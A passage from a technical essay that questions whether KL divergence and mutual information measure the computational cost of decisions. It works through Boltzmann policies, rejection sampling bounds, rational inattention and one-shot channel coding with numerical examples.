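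For a club of 10,000 people with d = 3, raising β from 1.39 to 1.40 puts e^β about 1% above the threshold and makes nδ²/d equal to 0.33. Raising β to 1.48 puts e^β 10% above the threshold and makes nδ²/d equal to 33. If the constant in the exponent were 1, the increase to 1.48 would multiply the number of steps by 2 × 10¹⁴. Other methods might be faster, but Ju and colleagues prove that a method with a substantially smaller exponent would give a correspondingly faster algorithm for SAT, the general version of 3-SAT.

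For d = 6, the threshold value of e^β is 0.76. At β = 0, e^β is 1, so even the default is above the threshold. Unless NP = RP, no polynomial-time program can draw a permitted committee almost uniformly at random in every such club. Yet an agent that does so has a KL of zero, so the theory treats its default as requiring no computation.

Sampling can be hard even when the default is just coin tosses and the quarrels affect only the utility. Suppose the default assigns each person to one of two teams by a coin toss, and the utility is the number of quarrelling pairs that end up on different teams. *Inapproximability of the Partition Function for the Antiferromagnetic Ising and Hard-Core Models (2012)* shows that approximating the partition function is again hard when β is above a threshold, unless NP = RP. Hardness of sampling follows by the standard reductions between the two tasks. If nobody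 has quarrelled with more than three others, the threshold is β = ln 3.

These results are about the worst networks, and many others are easy. If the members sit in a row and quarrel only with their neighbours, a program can draw a committee with exactly the right probabilities in one pass along the row, at any temperature. So how hard the policy is to follow depends on the network of quarrels, but the KL formula contains only the probabilities that the network produces.

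### When the default has to be optimal too

So far, the agent has known its default in advance. If it also has to choose the default that minimises its average KL, the policy and the default depend on each other. Researchers usually solve this with the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, as Garrido-Pérez, Simoens and colleagues (2026) describe in *Including the Cost of Irreducible Uncertainty in the Policy Compression Framework*. The algorithm starts from a guess for the default, computes the policy in every state, averages those policies across states to get a new default, and repeats.

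For example, suppose three days out of four are dry, and an agent decides each day whether to take a coat. The right choice is worth 1 and the wrong one 0, and the inverse temperature is ln 3. If the default is to take the coat half the time, the agent leaves it at home on 75% of dry days and 25% of wet ones. Over all days that averages 62.5%, which becomes the new default. The next rounds give 71.4% and 77.5%, and the figure keeps rising towards 100%, so the best policy is never to take the coat.

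That policy has a complexity of zero and takes no effort to execute, but the algorithm only approaches it, taking about 77 rounds to pass 99% and about 750 to pass 99.9%. Progress is slow because of this particular temperature, above which it becomes worth looking at the weather. At other temperatures, the error eventually shrinks by a roughly constant factor each round.

Each round also has to cover every state and action. With a million states and four actions, this means computing about four million weights, but with 100-bit states there are 2¹⁰⁰ states to cover. If the actions are assignments of workers to jobs, each state has its own table of values, and each round has to compute a permanent for every state.

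The convexity of the KL cost guarantees that the algorithm converges to the best policy. Garrido-Pérez and colleagues propose an additional penalty on the randomness that remains once the agent knows the state, and find that it removes this guarantee. The guarantee helps researchers who fit models to data, but it doesn't explain how an organism would arrive at the same policy.

### The as-if reply

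Ortega, Braun and their co-authors don't claim that the agent solves this optimisation problem, because weighing its own costs would lead to the infinite regress. They add that subtracting the cost of computation typically makes the problem harder. For example, the assignment problem takes about n³ steps to solve, but with the KL cost subtracted, its exact value is #P-hard to compute.

Their agent searches until it runs out of resources, and only seems to weigh utility against cost. Formally, it is a player in a game of incomplete information, where it doesn't know which of the possible cost functions C₁, C₂, … applies. It computes the best policy for U − C₁, then for U − C₂, and so on until an interruption forces it to act.

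This removes the regress, since the agent never reasons about its own limits. But some process still has to produce each policy on the list. If the cost functions are KL divided by increasing inverse temperatures, the policies are Boltzmann policies, and the agent must sample from whichever one it has reached when it is interrupted. In the committee problem, this sampling becomes hard once β passes the threshold, whether or not the agent knows β. So if an agent acts quickly, the as-if description can't be accurate for all such problems unless NP = RP. It may hold for the easy ones, or only approximately, or only for agents that take a very long time.

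A simple search can closely approximate the policy that the theory predicts. In Ortega and Braun's urn example, suppose an agent draws ten times with replacement from ten balls numbered 1 to 10 and keeps the highest number it draws. That number is 10 in 65% of runs, 9 in 24% and 8 in 8%. A Boltzmann policy with an inverse temperature of 1.05 gives 65%, 23% and 8%.

If we repaint the 10 as 100, the agent still ends with the top ball in 65% of runs and the 9 in 24%, because its search depends only on the order of the numbers. The Boltzmann policy at the same temperature, however, takes the top ball almost every time. If we lower the inverse temperature until the policy takes the top ball 65% of the time, it takes the 9 only about 4% of the time. So if the numbers are the utilities, no inverse temperature describes this agent well.

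A theorem by Ortega and Braun connects the two more generally. It bounds the difference between a Boltzmann policy with inverse temperature α and the distribution of the largest of α draws by e^(−(α−ξ)δ), where ξ and δ are positive constants. When α is smaller than ξ, the bound is above 1 and excludes nothing. When α is large, both distributions put almost all their probability on the best option, so they would agree even if they were otherwise unrelated. The theorem therefore provides little information about the intermediate range, where the agent makes the mistakes that the theory is supposed to explain.

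In the limit of many finely spaced numbers, the urn agent's choices have an exact Boltzmann distribution if the utility of a ball is the logarithm of the share of balls no larger than it. But any policy p that gives positive probability to the same actions as the default q is the Boltzmann policy for some utilities, namely U(a) = (1/β) log [p(a)/q(a)]. Ortega and colleagues note in a footnote that, for any given policy, one can construct an objective that makes it optimal. The as-if claim can therefore fail a test only if something other than the choices determines the utilities.

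The regress also doesn't favour KL over other costs, since the as-if reading applies equally to running time. An agent whose program stops after a fixed number of steps looks to an observer as if it had traded utility against time, and in that case the observer would be right to count the steps.

The reply works best when the options have no structure that a program could use. Ortega and colleagues give the example of finding the longest straw in a large, disordered pile, where there is no obvious way to do better than picking straws at random until one is long enough. The agent's work is then the number of straws it picks up, which can be compared directly with the KL. The problem of the manager with 20 workers does have structure, because the value of an assignment is the sum of its entries in the table, and the Hungarian algorithm uses this.

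## Do the costs of sampling make KL a measure of computing time?

A defender of KL can answer the earlier examples by saying that most deliberation is like looking for a long straw in a disordered pile, because the agent can only try its options one at a time. Its computing time then depends on the number of trials.

### Searching by random draws

Ortega and colleagues describe deliberation as a search of this kind. The agent draws possibilities at random from its default until one falls in a target set. If the target has probability P under the default, the agent needs 1/P draws on average. Ortega and colleagues define the cost of the decision as the logarithm of this average, divided by the inverse temperature. At an inverse temperature of 1, hitting a target with probability 1/1,024 takes 1,024 draws on average and has a cost of 10 bits.

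In the simplest case, the agent is indifferent among the options in the target set, so its final policy is the default restricted to that set. This makes each option in the set 1/P times as likely as before. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this factor, so it is exactly the logarithm of the expected number of draws. An agent that accepts anything in the top 1% of its options draws 100 times on average, and its policy has a KL of log₂ 100, or 6.6 bits. The equality also holds for an agent that draws until it gets one particular option.

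### The rejection sampler

The Boltzmann policy has no sharp line between acceptable and unacceptable options. To produce it, Ortega and colleagues use rejection sampling. The agent draws an option x from the default and accepts it with probability

exp(β(U(x) − U*)),

where U* is a target utility at least as high as that of the best option. If the two are equal, the agent always accepts the best option, and it accepts an option that is one unit worse with probability e^(−β). Accepted options then occur in proportion to q(x) exp(βU(x)), as in the Boltzmann policy, and the agent never has to compute the partition function Z.

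The expected number of draws is exp(βU*)/Z. When U* is the utility of the best option, this equals the maximum ratio, the largest value of the policy's probability divided by the default's. For the four actions with utilities 1, 0, 0 and 0 and a uniform default, the results are:

| Inverse temperature | Expected utility | KL in bits | Expected draws | Logarithm of expected draws, in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
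| 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| ln 3 | 0.50 | 0.21 | 2 | 1 |
| ln 9 | 0.75 | 0.79 | 3 | 1.58 |
| infinite | 1.00 | 2.00 | 4 | 2 |

Each additional quarter-unit of utility takes exactly one more draw but adds more KL than the previous quarter-unit did, so measuring this search by KL makes its returns appear to diminish when they are constant per draw.

In the middle rows, the logarithm of the expected draws is also larger than the KL. The derivation by Ortega and colleagues contains the reason. If a(x) is the probability of accepting option x, then

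log (expected draws) = KL(p‖q) + Σₓ p(x) log (1/a(x)).

At an inverse temperature of ln 3, the sum on the right is 0.79 bits, and adding 0.21 gives 1 bit. Ortega and colleagues interpret this sum as the average cost of reaching each particular choice, and they define utility as the negative of that cost, up to a constant. The KL is the additional cost of not knowing in advance which choice will result. So even in the derivation that links KL to search, KL is only part of the logarithm of the expected number of draws.

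Ortega and colleagues simulated the sampler on a million options, whose utilities were the squares of evenly spaced numbers between 0 and 1, assigned at random. The default was uniform, and they ran the search 300 times at each inverse temperature. The number of options inspected grew roughly in proportion to the inverse temperature, while the gains in utility got smaller. For these utilities, the formula gives an average of 99 draws at an inverse temperature of 50, for an expected utility of 0.98. Finding the best option by checking all of them would take a million evaluations. Doubling the inverse temperature to 100 raises the average number of draws to 199, the expected utility to 0.99 and the KL from 5.2 to 6.2 bits.

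The agent would need no more draws with a billion options than with a million if the spread of utilities were the same. Ortega and colleagues also show that splitting each option into finer variants leaves the number of draws unchanged if the variants together are worth as much as the original. This is an important point in favour of the theory, because the length of a random search depends on how rare the good options are, and KL, unlike a count of the options, also measures rarity.

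The agent needs to know the utility of the best option to set the sampler's target. If it sets the target to 1.1 instead of 1 at an inverse temperature of 50, it needs 148 times as many draws for each one it accepts, or about 14,700 on average. The policy and its KL stay the same. If it sets the target too low, it accepts every option above the target equally often, and the result is no longer the Boltzmann policy.

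### Keeping the best of m draws

An agent that doesn't know the best possible utility can draw a fixed number of options, m, and keep the best, as in Ortega and Braun's urn example. When utilities vary continuously, so that ties never occur, the KL divergence of its policy has a simple formula.

Let u be the share of the default's draws that are worse than a given option. Under the default, u is uniform between 0 and 1. The best of m draws is below u only if all m are, which has probability uᵐ, so its density is m·uᵐ⁻¹. The default's density is 1, so this is also the ratio of the two. Averaging its logarithm under the agent's policy gives

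KL = ln m + (m − 1) · E[ln u] = ln m − (m − 1)/m,

because the average of ln u under that policy is −1/m. The result is in natural units, and dividing by ln 2 converts it to bits:

| Draws | Average share of options worse than the choice | KL in bits | log₂ of the number of draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 67% | 0.28 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 91% | 2.02 | 3.32 |
| 100 | 99% | 5.22 | 6.64 |
| 1,000 | 99.9% | 8.52 | 9.97 |
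| 1,000,000 | 99.9999% | 18.49 | 19.93 |

Here KL measures computation in one sense. It rises with every extra draw, and the formula is the same for any continuous distribution of utilities. A researcher who knew that an agent searched this way could calculate the number of draws from its KL.

But the number of draws grows exponentially with KL, not in proportion to it. Going from 10 draws to 20 adds 0.93 bits, and going from 500,000 to a million adds 1 bit. If each draw takes one second, the first change adds ten seconds and the other adds nearly six days. A penalty proportional to KL rises by almost the same amount in both cases.

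In one version of Ortega and Braun's urn example, high numbers are rare and each draw subtracts 0.02 from the agent's utility. The agent does best to stop after about 35 draws, when another draw would raise the expected maximum by less than 0.02. This penalty is linear in the number of draws, so it isn't a KL penalty. An agent whose time has a constant value should use a linear penalty.

With enough parallel processors, KL approximates how long an agent takes to choose, but not how much computation it does. Ortega and colleagues point out that an agent that inspects N options in parallel can search them exhaustively in time of order log N. With 1,024 processors, for example, an agent can evaluate 1,024 draws at once and find the best in ten rounds of pairwise comparisons. For m draws, the number of rounds is log₂ m, which exceeds the KL by at most 1.44 bits. But the agent still makes 1,024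 evaluations, and each additional bit requires twice as many processors.

### Reading the inverse temperature as a number of draws

Ortega and Braun conclude from their theorem on the largest of α draws that the inverse temperature of a Boltzmann policy can be interpreted as a number of draws. They go further in *Free Energy and the Generalized Optimality Equations for Sequential Decision Making* (2012), saying that inverse temperatures correspond directly to computational effort.

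However, the theorem allows the draws to come from any distribution M that gives every option a positive probability. Suppose there are two options, worth 1 and 0, and the default is uniform. The Boltzmann policy takes the better one 99% of the time at an inverse temperature of 4.6. If M produces the better option once in a million draws, the agent needs 4.6 million draws to find it with 99% probability, but it needs only one if M produces that option 99% of the time. The theorem covers both cases, so we can't use it to work out how many draws correspond to an inverse temperature of 4.6.

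Requiring M to be the default wouldn't fix this, because the inverse temperature depends on the units of utility. Measuring utility in cents instead of dollars divides the inverse temperature by 100 but changes neither the policy nor the number of draws an agent makes.

The theorem states that the constants in its bound depend only on M, but those in the proof by Ortega and Braun also depend on the utilities and the default. They have to. If two options differ in utility by a millionth, a Boltzmann policy with a uniform default stays close to 50–50 until the inverse temperature is in the hundreds of thousands, while the best of 20 fair draws is almost always the better option. (The proof also uses the largest of several rates of convergence where it needs the smallest, but this is easy to repair.)

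### The maximum ratio

The rejection sampler needs as many draws as the maximum ratio. Flamich (2024), in *Data Compression with Relative Entropy Coding*, defines a selection sampler as any method that draws independently from the default, decides when to stop without seeing future draws, and returns one of the options it has drawn. The paper proves that if the returned option has exactly the distribution p, the expected number of draws is at least the maximum ratio, so no selection sampler can get closer than the rejection sampler to what KL suggests.

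For a finite set of options, the proof takes a few lines. Let x be the option with the largest ratio p(x)/q(x). The agent can return x only if it has drawn x, so the probability of returning it is at most the expected number of times it comes up. Each draw is x with probability q(x), so this expected number is q(x) times the expected number of draws. The agent has to return x with probability p(x), and therefore

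expected draws ≥ p(x)/q(x).

Flamich notes that the running time depends on the logarithm of the maximum ratio p/q, which is the Rényi divergence of infinite order, although one would naturally guess that it depends on KL. KL is the average of log p/q under the policy, while the Rényi divergence is the maximum. The two are equal when all the options the policy takes have the same ratio, as in the search for a target set. Otherwise the maximum is larger, and the difference can be enormous.

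Suppose there are 2⁴⁰ options, about 1.1 trillion, and the default is uniform. The agent's policy follows the default 99% of the time and takes one particular option, the favourite, the remaining 1% of the time. The favourite's ratio is 0.99 + 0.01 × 2⁴⁰, or about 1.1 × 10¹⁰, and the ratio of every other option is 0.99. The KL is then

0.01 × log₂(1.1 × 10¹⁰) + 0.99 × log₂ 0.99 = 0.334 − 0.014 = 0.32 bits.

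Exact rejection sampling takes about 10¹⁰ draws on average. An agent that draws from the same default until it gets one of the best 80% of the options also has a KL of 0.32 bits, but takes only 1.25 draws on average.

The theory covers the policy with a favourite, which is the Boltzmann policy at an inverse temperature of 23.1 if the favourite has utility 1 and all other options have utility 0. To sample from this policy, the agent could use a random number to choose between two procedures. With probability 99%, it makes one draw and returns the result. With probability 1%, it keeps drawing until the favourite appears, which takes 2⁴⁰ draws on average. The expected number of draws is therefore 0.99 + 0.01 × 2⁴⁰, which is exactly the maximum ratio. KL gives the rare long searches little weight because it averages the logarithm of the ratio, but a computer has to carry out every draw.

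Averaging over states causes a similar problem. Suppose an agent needs one draw in half of the states, where the KL is 0 bits, and 2²⁰ draws in the other half, where it is 20 bits. The average KL is 10 bits, which corresponds to about a thousand draws, but the average number of draws is about 524,000. *Data Compression with Stochastic Codes* (Flamich and Gündüz, 2026) gives the general inequality that, if the default is the agent's average policy, the expected number of draws is at least 2 to the power of the policy complexity.

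They also describe a case in which this number is infinite. In terms of decisions, the state could be the position of a target, which follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and the action could be where the agent reaches, with a normally distributed error. If the variance of the error is a third of σ², the policy complexity is 1 bit. With the average policy as the default, rejection sampling takes 2 draws when the target is in the centre, about 15 when it is 2σ away and about 537,000 when it is 5σ away. As targets get farther from the centre, the number of draws grows as fast as their probability falls, so the average over all targets is infinite. An agent that can add a random error to the position it sees can follow the same policy without searching.

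### Allowing a small error

A defender can fairly object to a lower bound for exact sampling, because real agents don't need exact probabilities. In the example with a favourite, an agent that may be off by 1% in total variation distance can follow its default, which takes only one draw. Total variation distance is the largest difference between two policies in the probability they give to any set of options, and ignoring the favourite changes no such probability by more than 1%.

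But this only works because the allowed error is as large as the favourite's extra weight. If the extra weight is 2% instead of 1%, the KL is 0.66 bits, and the agent has to return the favourite at least 1% of the time to stay within an error of 1%. By the argument behind Flamich's bound, this takes at least 0.01 × 2⁴⁰, or about 1.1 × 10¹⁰, draws on average, while the exponential of the KL, 2^0.66, is 1.6.

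Block and Polyanskiy (2023), in *The Sample Complexity of Approximate Rejection Sampling*, determine how many draws an agent needs given only the KL and the allowed error ε. Apart from logarithmic factors, exp(KL/ε) draws are enough, with KL in natural units, and some policies require nearly that many. They modify rejection sampling to ignore every option whose ratio exceeds a cutoff. The cutoff determines the number of draws, and the policy's total probability for the ignored options determines the error. A low KL only loosely limits how much probability the policy can give to options with very high ratios.

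Keeping the best of 100 draws gives a KL of 5.22 bits. Dividing this by an allowed error ε of 1% makes exp(KL/ε) equal to 2⁵²², yet an agent can produce the policy exactly with 100 draws. Running times can therefore differ greatly for the same KL and allowed error.

For some policies, though, about exp(KL) draws are enough. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015) prove a similar result for importance sampling in *The sample size required in importance sampling*. Importance sampling estimates an average under one distribution from draws from another, weighting each draw by the ratio of the two probabilities. An agent could use it to estimate the expected utility of a policy while drawing only from its default. Chatterjee and Diaconis show that the estimate needs about exp(KL) draws if the logarithm of the ratio is usually close to its average under the policy. With far fewer draws, it fails for at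 least some quantities the agent might want to estimate.

The average of that logarithm is the KL. If the logarithm is rarely far from its average, nearly all the options the policy takes have a ratio of about exp(KL). Together these options have a probability of about exp(−KL) under the default, so an agent has to draw about exp(KL) times from the default to hit one of them. Under the same condition, an agent that has to choose an option can set the cutoff a little above exp(KL) and ignore very little of the policy's probability.

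In an example from Chatterjee and Diaconis, an agent must cross a square grid from one corner to the opposite one, moving only up or right. The policy chooses uniformly among all such paths. The default tosses a fair coin at every step until the path reaches the top or right edge, after which only one route remains. For a grid with n steps on each side, exp(KL) is about √(πn)/4, or 44 for n = 10,000. The maximum ratio of a path's probability under the policy to its probability under the default is only twice that, so exact rejection sampling takes about 89 draws on average. Here KL is a good guide to the number of draws, even though the number of possible paths has about 6,000 digits.

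The condition also holds for many decisions made up of many small, independent parts. Another of their examples compares two binomial distributions, which give the number of heads in N coin tosses. If the default uses fair coins and the policy uses coins that land heads 90% of the time, the KL is 0.531 bits per toss. For 5,000 tosses, the KL is 2,655 bits, and the logarithm of the ratio typically varies by about 67 bits around this average. The logarithm of the maximum ratio is 4,240 bits, so allowing a small error reduces the number of draws from 2⁴²⁴⁰ to roughly 2²⁶⁵⁵.

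Even then, KL gives the approximate size of the exponent and not the number of draws, because a variation of 67 bits changes that number by a factor of 10²⁰. *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (2026) points out that the results of Chatterjee and Diaconis don't determine whether sample sizes in a range around exp(KL) are enough, and gives a necessary and sufficient condition that does. The condition of Chatterjee and Diaconis fails in the example with a 1% favourite, because the logarithm of the ratio is −0.014 bits in 99% of decisions and 33.4 bits in the rest, so it is almost never near its average of 0.32.

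### Options without structure, and a fixed cost for each

These are all counts of draws. To convert them into running times, Ortega and colleagues explicitly assume that the set of options has no particular structure and that evaluating an option takes a constant number of steps.

Many sets of options have structure, because they are ordered or made up of parts. An agent with 90% coins can toss them 5,000 times instead of drawing 2²⁶⁵⁵ times from its default, just as an agent that can read an n-bit target can copy it. Flamich's lower bound doesn't apply to these agents, because they don't choose from a list of the default's draws. Structure doesn't always help this much, since the hard cases of sampling from a Boltzmann policy are also structured.

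When the options have the right structure, running time can be proportional to a number of bits, but that number isn't the KL. Flamich and Gündüz describe samplers for options on a line, where the ratio of the policy to the default has a single peak. These samplers repeatedly divide the line and discard the parts that can't contain the result. Their expected running time grows in proportion to the logarithm of the maximum ratio, an exponential improvement over drawing at random. If the 2⁴⁰ options were in a row and the agent could calculate the probability of any stretch of the row, this logarithm would be about 33 bits, while the KL would still be 0.32 bits.

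The assumption of constant evaluation time leaves out what is often the longest part of deliberation. For a hard yes-or-no question, drawing the right answer from a uniform default takes two attempts on average, but checking an answer may take years. A decision with a higher KL can also take less time than one with a lower KL. Suppose an agent must find the best of four business plans, each of which takes an hour to assess, and the best of 1,024 photographs, each of which takes a second. With uniform defaults, choosing the plan has a KL of 2 bits and takes four hours, while choosing the photograph has a KL of 10 bits and takes about 17 minutes.

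## Do limits on communication make KL the right cost?

Sampling ties KL to running time only under special conditions, so someone defending KL as a cost may argue that the scarce resource is communication instead of time. An agent has to send information from the part that observes the world to the part that acts, and the link between them may have limited capacity. Information theory measures the information sent over such a link in bits. The relevant quantity is the mutual information between states and actions, which is the policy complexity.

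### An agent as a channel

Economists call this idea rational inattention. *Implications of rational inattention* (Sims, 2003) models an agent whose actions can depend on its observations only through a communication channel with finite capacity. A channel is defined by the probability of each possible output given each possible input. Its capacity is the largest mutual information between input and output over all input distributions. *Rational Inattention* (Sims, 2006) motivates the idea with the example of investors, who use little of the vast amount of information about stocks that newspapers and the internet offer at almost no cost. *Discrete Actions in Information-Constrained Decision Problems* (Jung, Kim and colleagues, 2019) calls capacity a "natural measure" of the cost of turning information into action.

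Psychologists use the same limit under the name policy compression. Liu, Lai and colleagues (2024), in *An information-theoretic perspective on speed-accuracy trade-offs and set-size effects*, look for the policy that maximizes expected reward while keeping policy complexity below a fixed capacity. The solution is again a Boltzmann policy with a learned default.

In this mechanism, an encoder observes the state and produces a codeword, a string of bits. A link carries the codeword to a decoder, which turns it into an action. Liu and colleagues assume a Huffman code, which gives frequent messages short codewords. They also assume that the decoder reads bits at a constant rate, so longer codewords mean slower responses.

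### What Shannon's theorems guarantee

Shannon's source coding theorem concerns messages that must arrive exactly. If they have entropy H, every uniquely decodable code uses at least H bits per message on average, and some code comes within 1 bit of that. His theorem on noisy channels shows that a link with capacity C can carry up to C bits per use with an arbitrarily low error rate. Policy complexity comes from a third result, the rate–distortion theorem, which allows the decoder to choose badly some of the time. It shows that the minimum number of bits the link must carry per decision to reach a given expected utility is the lowest mutual information of any policy that reaches it.

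In the problem with four equally likely states and four actions, the policy that takes the best action half the time has a policy complexity of 0.21 bits. No codeword is 0.21 bits long, so the encoder can only reach this rate by encoding many decisions together. Suppose the encoder receives the states for the next 1,000 decisions, and both it and the decoder have the same codebook of random sequences of 1,000 actions. The encoder searches for a sequence that takes the best action in at least 500 positions. A random sequence takes the best action in 250 positions on average, and in at least 500 with a probability of about 2⁻²¹². A codebook a few times larger than 2²¹² therefore almost certainly contains a suitable sequence. The encoder sends the sequence's number in the codebook, which takes about 215 bits, or 0.215 bits per decision.

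The theorem counts only those 215 bits. The agent has to know all 1,000 states before it takes the first action, and the encoder has to search a codebook with more than 10⁶⁴ entries. Engineers have designed structured codes that avoid such a search, but Shannon's theorem doesn't depend on them, because it sets no limit on the computation used for encoding and decoding.

### Decisions made one at a time

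Most agents have to act before they see the next state. Laming (2010), in *Statistical Information and Uncertainty*, made this objection to psychologists who had explained reaction times by channel capacity. A person in such an experiment responds to "single stimuli, one at a time", and so has no opportunity for the coding that Shannon's theorem requires. The conditions Laming lists for the theorem include infinitely long messages and a store that permits infinite delay. Hébert and Woodford (2017), in *Rational Inattention and Sequential Information Sampling*, raise the same objection to rational inattention. They doubt that theorems about block coding justify a limit on how precisely someone perceives an individual decision problem.

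The objection matters little if the policy is deterministic. The largest task in Liu and colleagues' experiments has six pictures, each with a different best key. If the pictures are equally likely, always choosing the best key has a policy complexity of 2.58 bits. A code with two 2-bit codewords and four 3-bit codewords can send a single choice in 2.67 bits on average.

The difference is larger for noisy policies. For example, an agent might need to take the best of four actions half the time, with its encoder and decoder handling one decision at a time. They can use a shared random number to decide when to communicate. In a third of decisions, the encoder names the best action in 2 bits. In the others, it sends nothing, and the decoder uses the shared number to pick an action at random. The agent then takes the best action with probability 1/3 + 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/2 and each of the others with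 probability 1/6, as the Boltzmann policy requires. The average message is 2/3 of a bit, so 1,000 decisions take 667 bits instead of 215.

### How to send a single action

No scheme for single decisions can do better than 2/3 of a bit here. This follows from a lower bound in *Functional Information, Optimal Channel Simulation and Lossy Source Coding* (Flamich, Hill and colleagues, 2026), which defines a quantity called functional information. For a given action, let w(ℓ) be the probability of a state in which the action is at least ℓ times as likely as it is on average. The area under w is 1, so w is a probability density. Functional information is the entropy of w, −∫ w log₂ w dℓ, averaged over the actions. In the example, an action is twice as likely as average in a quarter of the states and two-thirds as likely in the rest. So w is 1 up to ℓ = 2/3 and 1/4 from there to ℓ = 2, and its entropy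 is 4/3 × 1/4 × 2 = 2/3 of a bit.

Policy complexity is still a good approximation when it is large. Li and El Gamal (2017), in *Strong Functional Representation Lemma and Applications to Coding Theorems*, proved that a sender can convey one action from any policy in at most

I + log₂(I + 1) + 5

bits on average, where I is the policy complexity, and never in fewer than I.

When the number of actions is finite, the sender and receiver in their method share one random number per action, drawn from an exponential distribution. The sender divides each number by the probability that the policy gives to the action in the current state, and chooses the action with the smallest result. This selects each action with exactly the probability the policy gives it. To tell the receiver which action was chosen, the sender divides the original random numbers by the actions' average probabilities, sorts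 the results from smallest to largest, and sends the chosen action's rank.

Suppose the shared numbers for the four actions are 0.9, 0.4, 1.5 and 0.6, and the first action is best. The sender divides them by the policy's probabilities, 1/2, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/6, and gets 1.8, 2.4, 9 and 3.6. The first result is the smallest, so the sender chooses the first action. The average probabilities are all equal, so the sender can rank the actions by their original numbers, and 0.9 is the third smallest. The sender transmits "3", and the receiver sorts the same numbers and takes the action with the third smallest, which is the first action.

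Low ranks are the most common, so they get the shortest codewords. The average logarithm of the rank is at most about 1.5 bits more than I. The message also has to mark where the rank ends, which adds the term log₂(I + 1).

Later work reduced the constant. Li (2026), in *The Optimal Constant for One-Shot Channel Simulation and Strong Functional Representation Lemma*, proves a bound that allows a message of I + log₂(I + 2) + 2 bits:

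| Policy complexity in bits | Bound from Li and El Gamal | Bound from Li | Excess of Li's bound over policy complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.0 | 4.6 | 358% |
| 10 | 18.5 | 15.6 | 56% |
| 100 | 111.7 | 108.7 | 8.7% |
| 1,000 | 1,015.0 | 1,012.0 | 1.2% |

This largely answers Laming's objection for decisions with hundreds of bits. The bounds are of little use for the decisions in most laboratory experiments, such as which of six keys to press, because naming the key directly never takes more than 3 bits.

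The logarithmic term is necessary for some policies. Li constructs examples in which the agent picks at random from a set of acceptable actions whose size varies greatly between states. For other policies, the shortest message is within a constant of I. Two policies with the same mutual information can therefore need messages of different lengths, even before counting computation. Functional information doesn't have this gap. Flamich and colleagues show that, for every policy, it is within 1.45 bits of the smallest possible entropy of the message, and the average length is at most 1 bit more than this entropy.

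In *Information-Theoretic Neural Decoding Reproduces Several Laws of Human Behavior*, Christie, Johnson and Schrater (2023) answer Laming with a model that doesn't need an efficient code. In most of their simulations, each message has its own simulated neuron, which fires faster when the encoder sends that message. The decoder counts spikes, updates the probability of every message, and stops when the uncertainty falls below a threshold. The average decoding time grows with the logarithm of the number of messages. But 1,024 messages require 1,024 neurons and 1,024 probabilities to keep updating, so the time grows with the number of bits only because all this work happens in parallel.

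The cost can also be derived from a gradual accumulation of evidence instead of from codes. In Hébert and Woodford's model, the agent performs a very large number of tiny experiments and stops when it is confident enough to act. For one family of costs per experiment, the agent makes the same choices as it would if its cost were mutual information. Other families lead to different costs, so the choice of mutual information depends on what the modeller assumes about each experiment. The model also assigns no cost to updating the agent's probability for every possible state, which would mean updating 2¹⁰⁰ numbers if the state had 100 bits.

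### The work of the encoder

All the coding schemes above leave a large part of the encoder's computation uncounted. In Li and El Gamal's method, the encoder divides by the policy's probabilities in the current state, so it must already have computed them. It must then do more computation to choose which action to send. Flamich notes that most methods of this kind would need thousands of years to encode even a thumbnail-sized image, because they search much like a rejection sampler.

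If the policy is deterministic, the shortest codeword is effectively the name of the action. The earlier random table gives one of four actions for each of a million equally likely states, and a Huffman code for those states has codewords of 20 bits. To reach the policy complexity of 2 bits, the encoder has to discard everything about the state except its action. It can only do that by looking up the action, so it needs the whole table, and the decoder has nothing left to compute.

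The clearest example of how much work the encoder can do is parity, which is whether a random string of n bits has an even number of ones. If the state is the string and the action is the answer, they share 1 bit of information for any n, but the encoder has to read every bit because changing any one of them changes the answer. If it has read only 999 of 1,000 bits, the agent can do no better than guess, because the last bit is equally likely to make the total even or odd. A policy that copies the first bit of the state also has a mutual information of 1 bit, but its encoder reads only that bit.

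One might put the bottleneck earlier, between the world and the encoder. What the agent reads then shares 1,000 bits with the state if it computes parity and 1 bit if it copies, which correctly ranks parity as the task that needs more computation. The agent must also read very accurately to compute parity reliably. If it misreads each bit with a probability of one in a thousand, it still takes in 989 bits, but its parity answer is right only 57% of the time and shares 0.013 bits with the state.

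Adding this correction to rational inattention requires an extra assumption. Sims considers it central that the agent chooses the form of its uncertainty as well as the amount, and that capacity is the only limit on this choice. An agent with a capacity of 1 bit can therefore choose the parity of the string as its signal, as if something in front of the channel had already counted the ones. A modeller could forbid this and let the agent observe only individual bits. The cost would then measure how much the agent reads, but not the computation it does afterwards. For a typical yes-or-no function of 100 bits, the agent would read at most 100 bits, but computing the function takes about 10²⁸ gates.

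Hébert and Woodford discuss a case from an experiment in which people see 100 red and blue balls and have to say which colour is more common. If the reward depends only on being right, a mutual information cost implies that people are equally accurate with 98 red balls and with 51, but they are in fact more accurate with 98. A simple way to decide is to look at balls in random order and report the majority colour among them. The answer is one of two words in both cases, but the number of balls needed differs. With 98 red balls, looking at one is enough to be right 98% of the time. With 51, reaching the same accuracy takes 99 balls, because someone who looked at 98 would still be wrong 13% of the time.

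Sims recognises a similar limit for information that an agent must first produce. The head of a drug company might order a clinical trial of a new drug, ask a focus group to choose between two packages, or step outside to see if it is raining. If both answers are equally likely beforehand, each of these yields 1 bit, but Sims says that thinking of them as bits under a capacity constraint doesn't help. He does treat bits as a reasonably good measure of processing freely available information. Parity is also a counterexample to that, because an agent that can see the whole string still has to count.

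### An operator with a narrow link

Mutual information is the right cost if the encoder already knows what to do. Suppose an operator controls a machine at the bottom of a mine through a link that carries 1 bit per second. The operator always knows which of four commands is right, and the four commands are right in 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8 of cases. With the codewords 0, 10, 110 and 111, the average command takes 1.75 seconds to send. The policy complexity is 1.75 bits, so no code can make the average shorter.

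The default also has a literal meaning here, because it determines the code. If the link's designers had expected all four commands to be equally common, they would have used 2 bits for each. The policy's KL from this uniform default is 2 bits per command. Of these, 1.75 are the policy complexity. The other 0.25 are the KL of the actual command frequencies from uniform, which is how many extra bits per command the link uses because its code was designed for the wrong frequencies.

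If every bit also drains the machine's battery, the operator has a reason to accept mistakes that save bits. With long blocks of commands, the best compromise is a Boltzmann policy whose inverse temperature depends on how much saving a bit matters relative to avoiding mistakes. For single commands, functional information gives a better estimate of the message length. Here the theory measures the use of a real resource in a known unit. But a command takes the same time to send whether the operator chose it at a glance or after a week of calculation.

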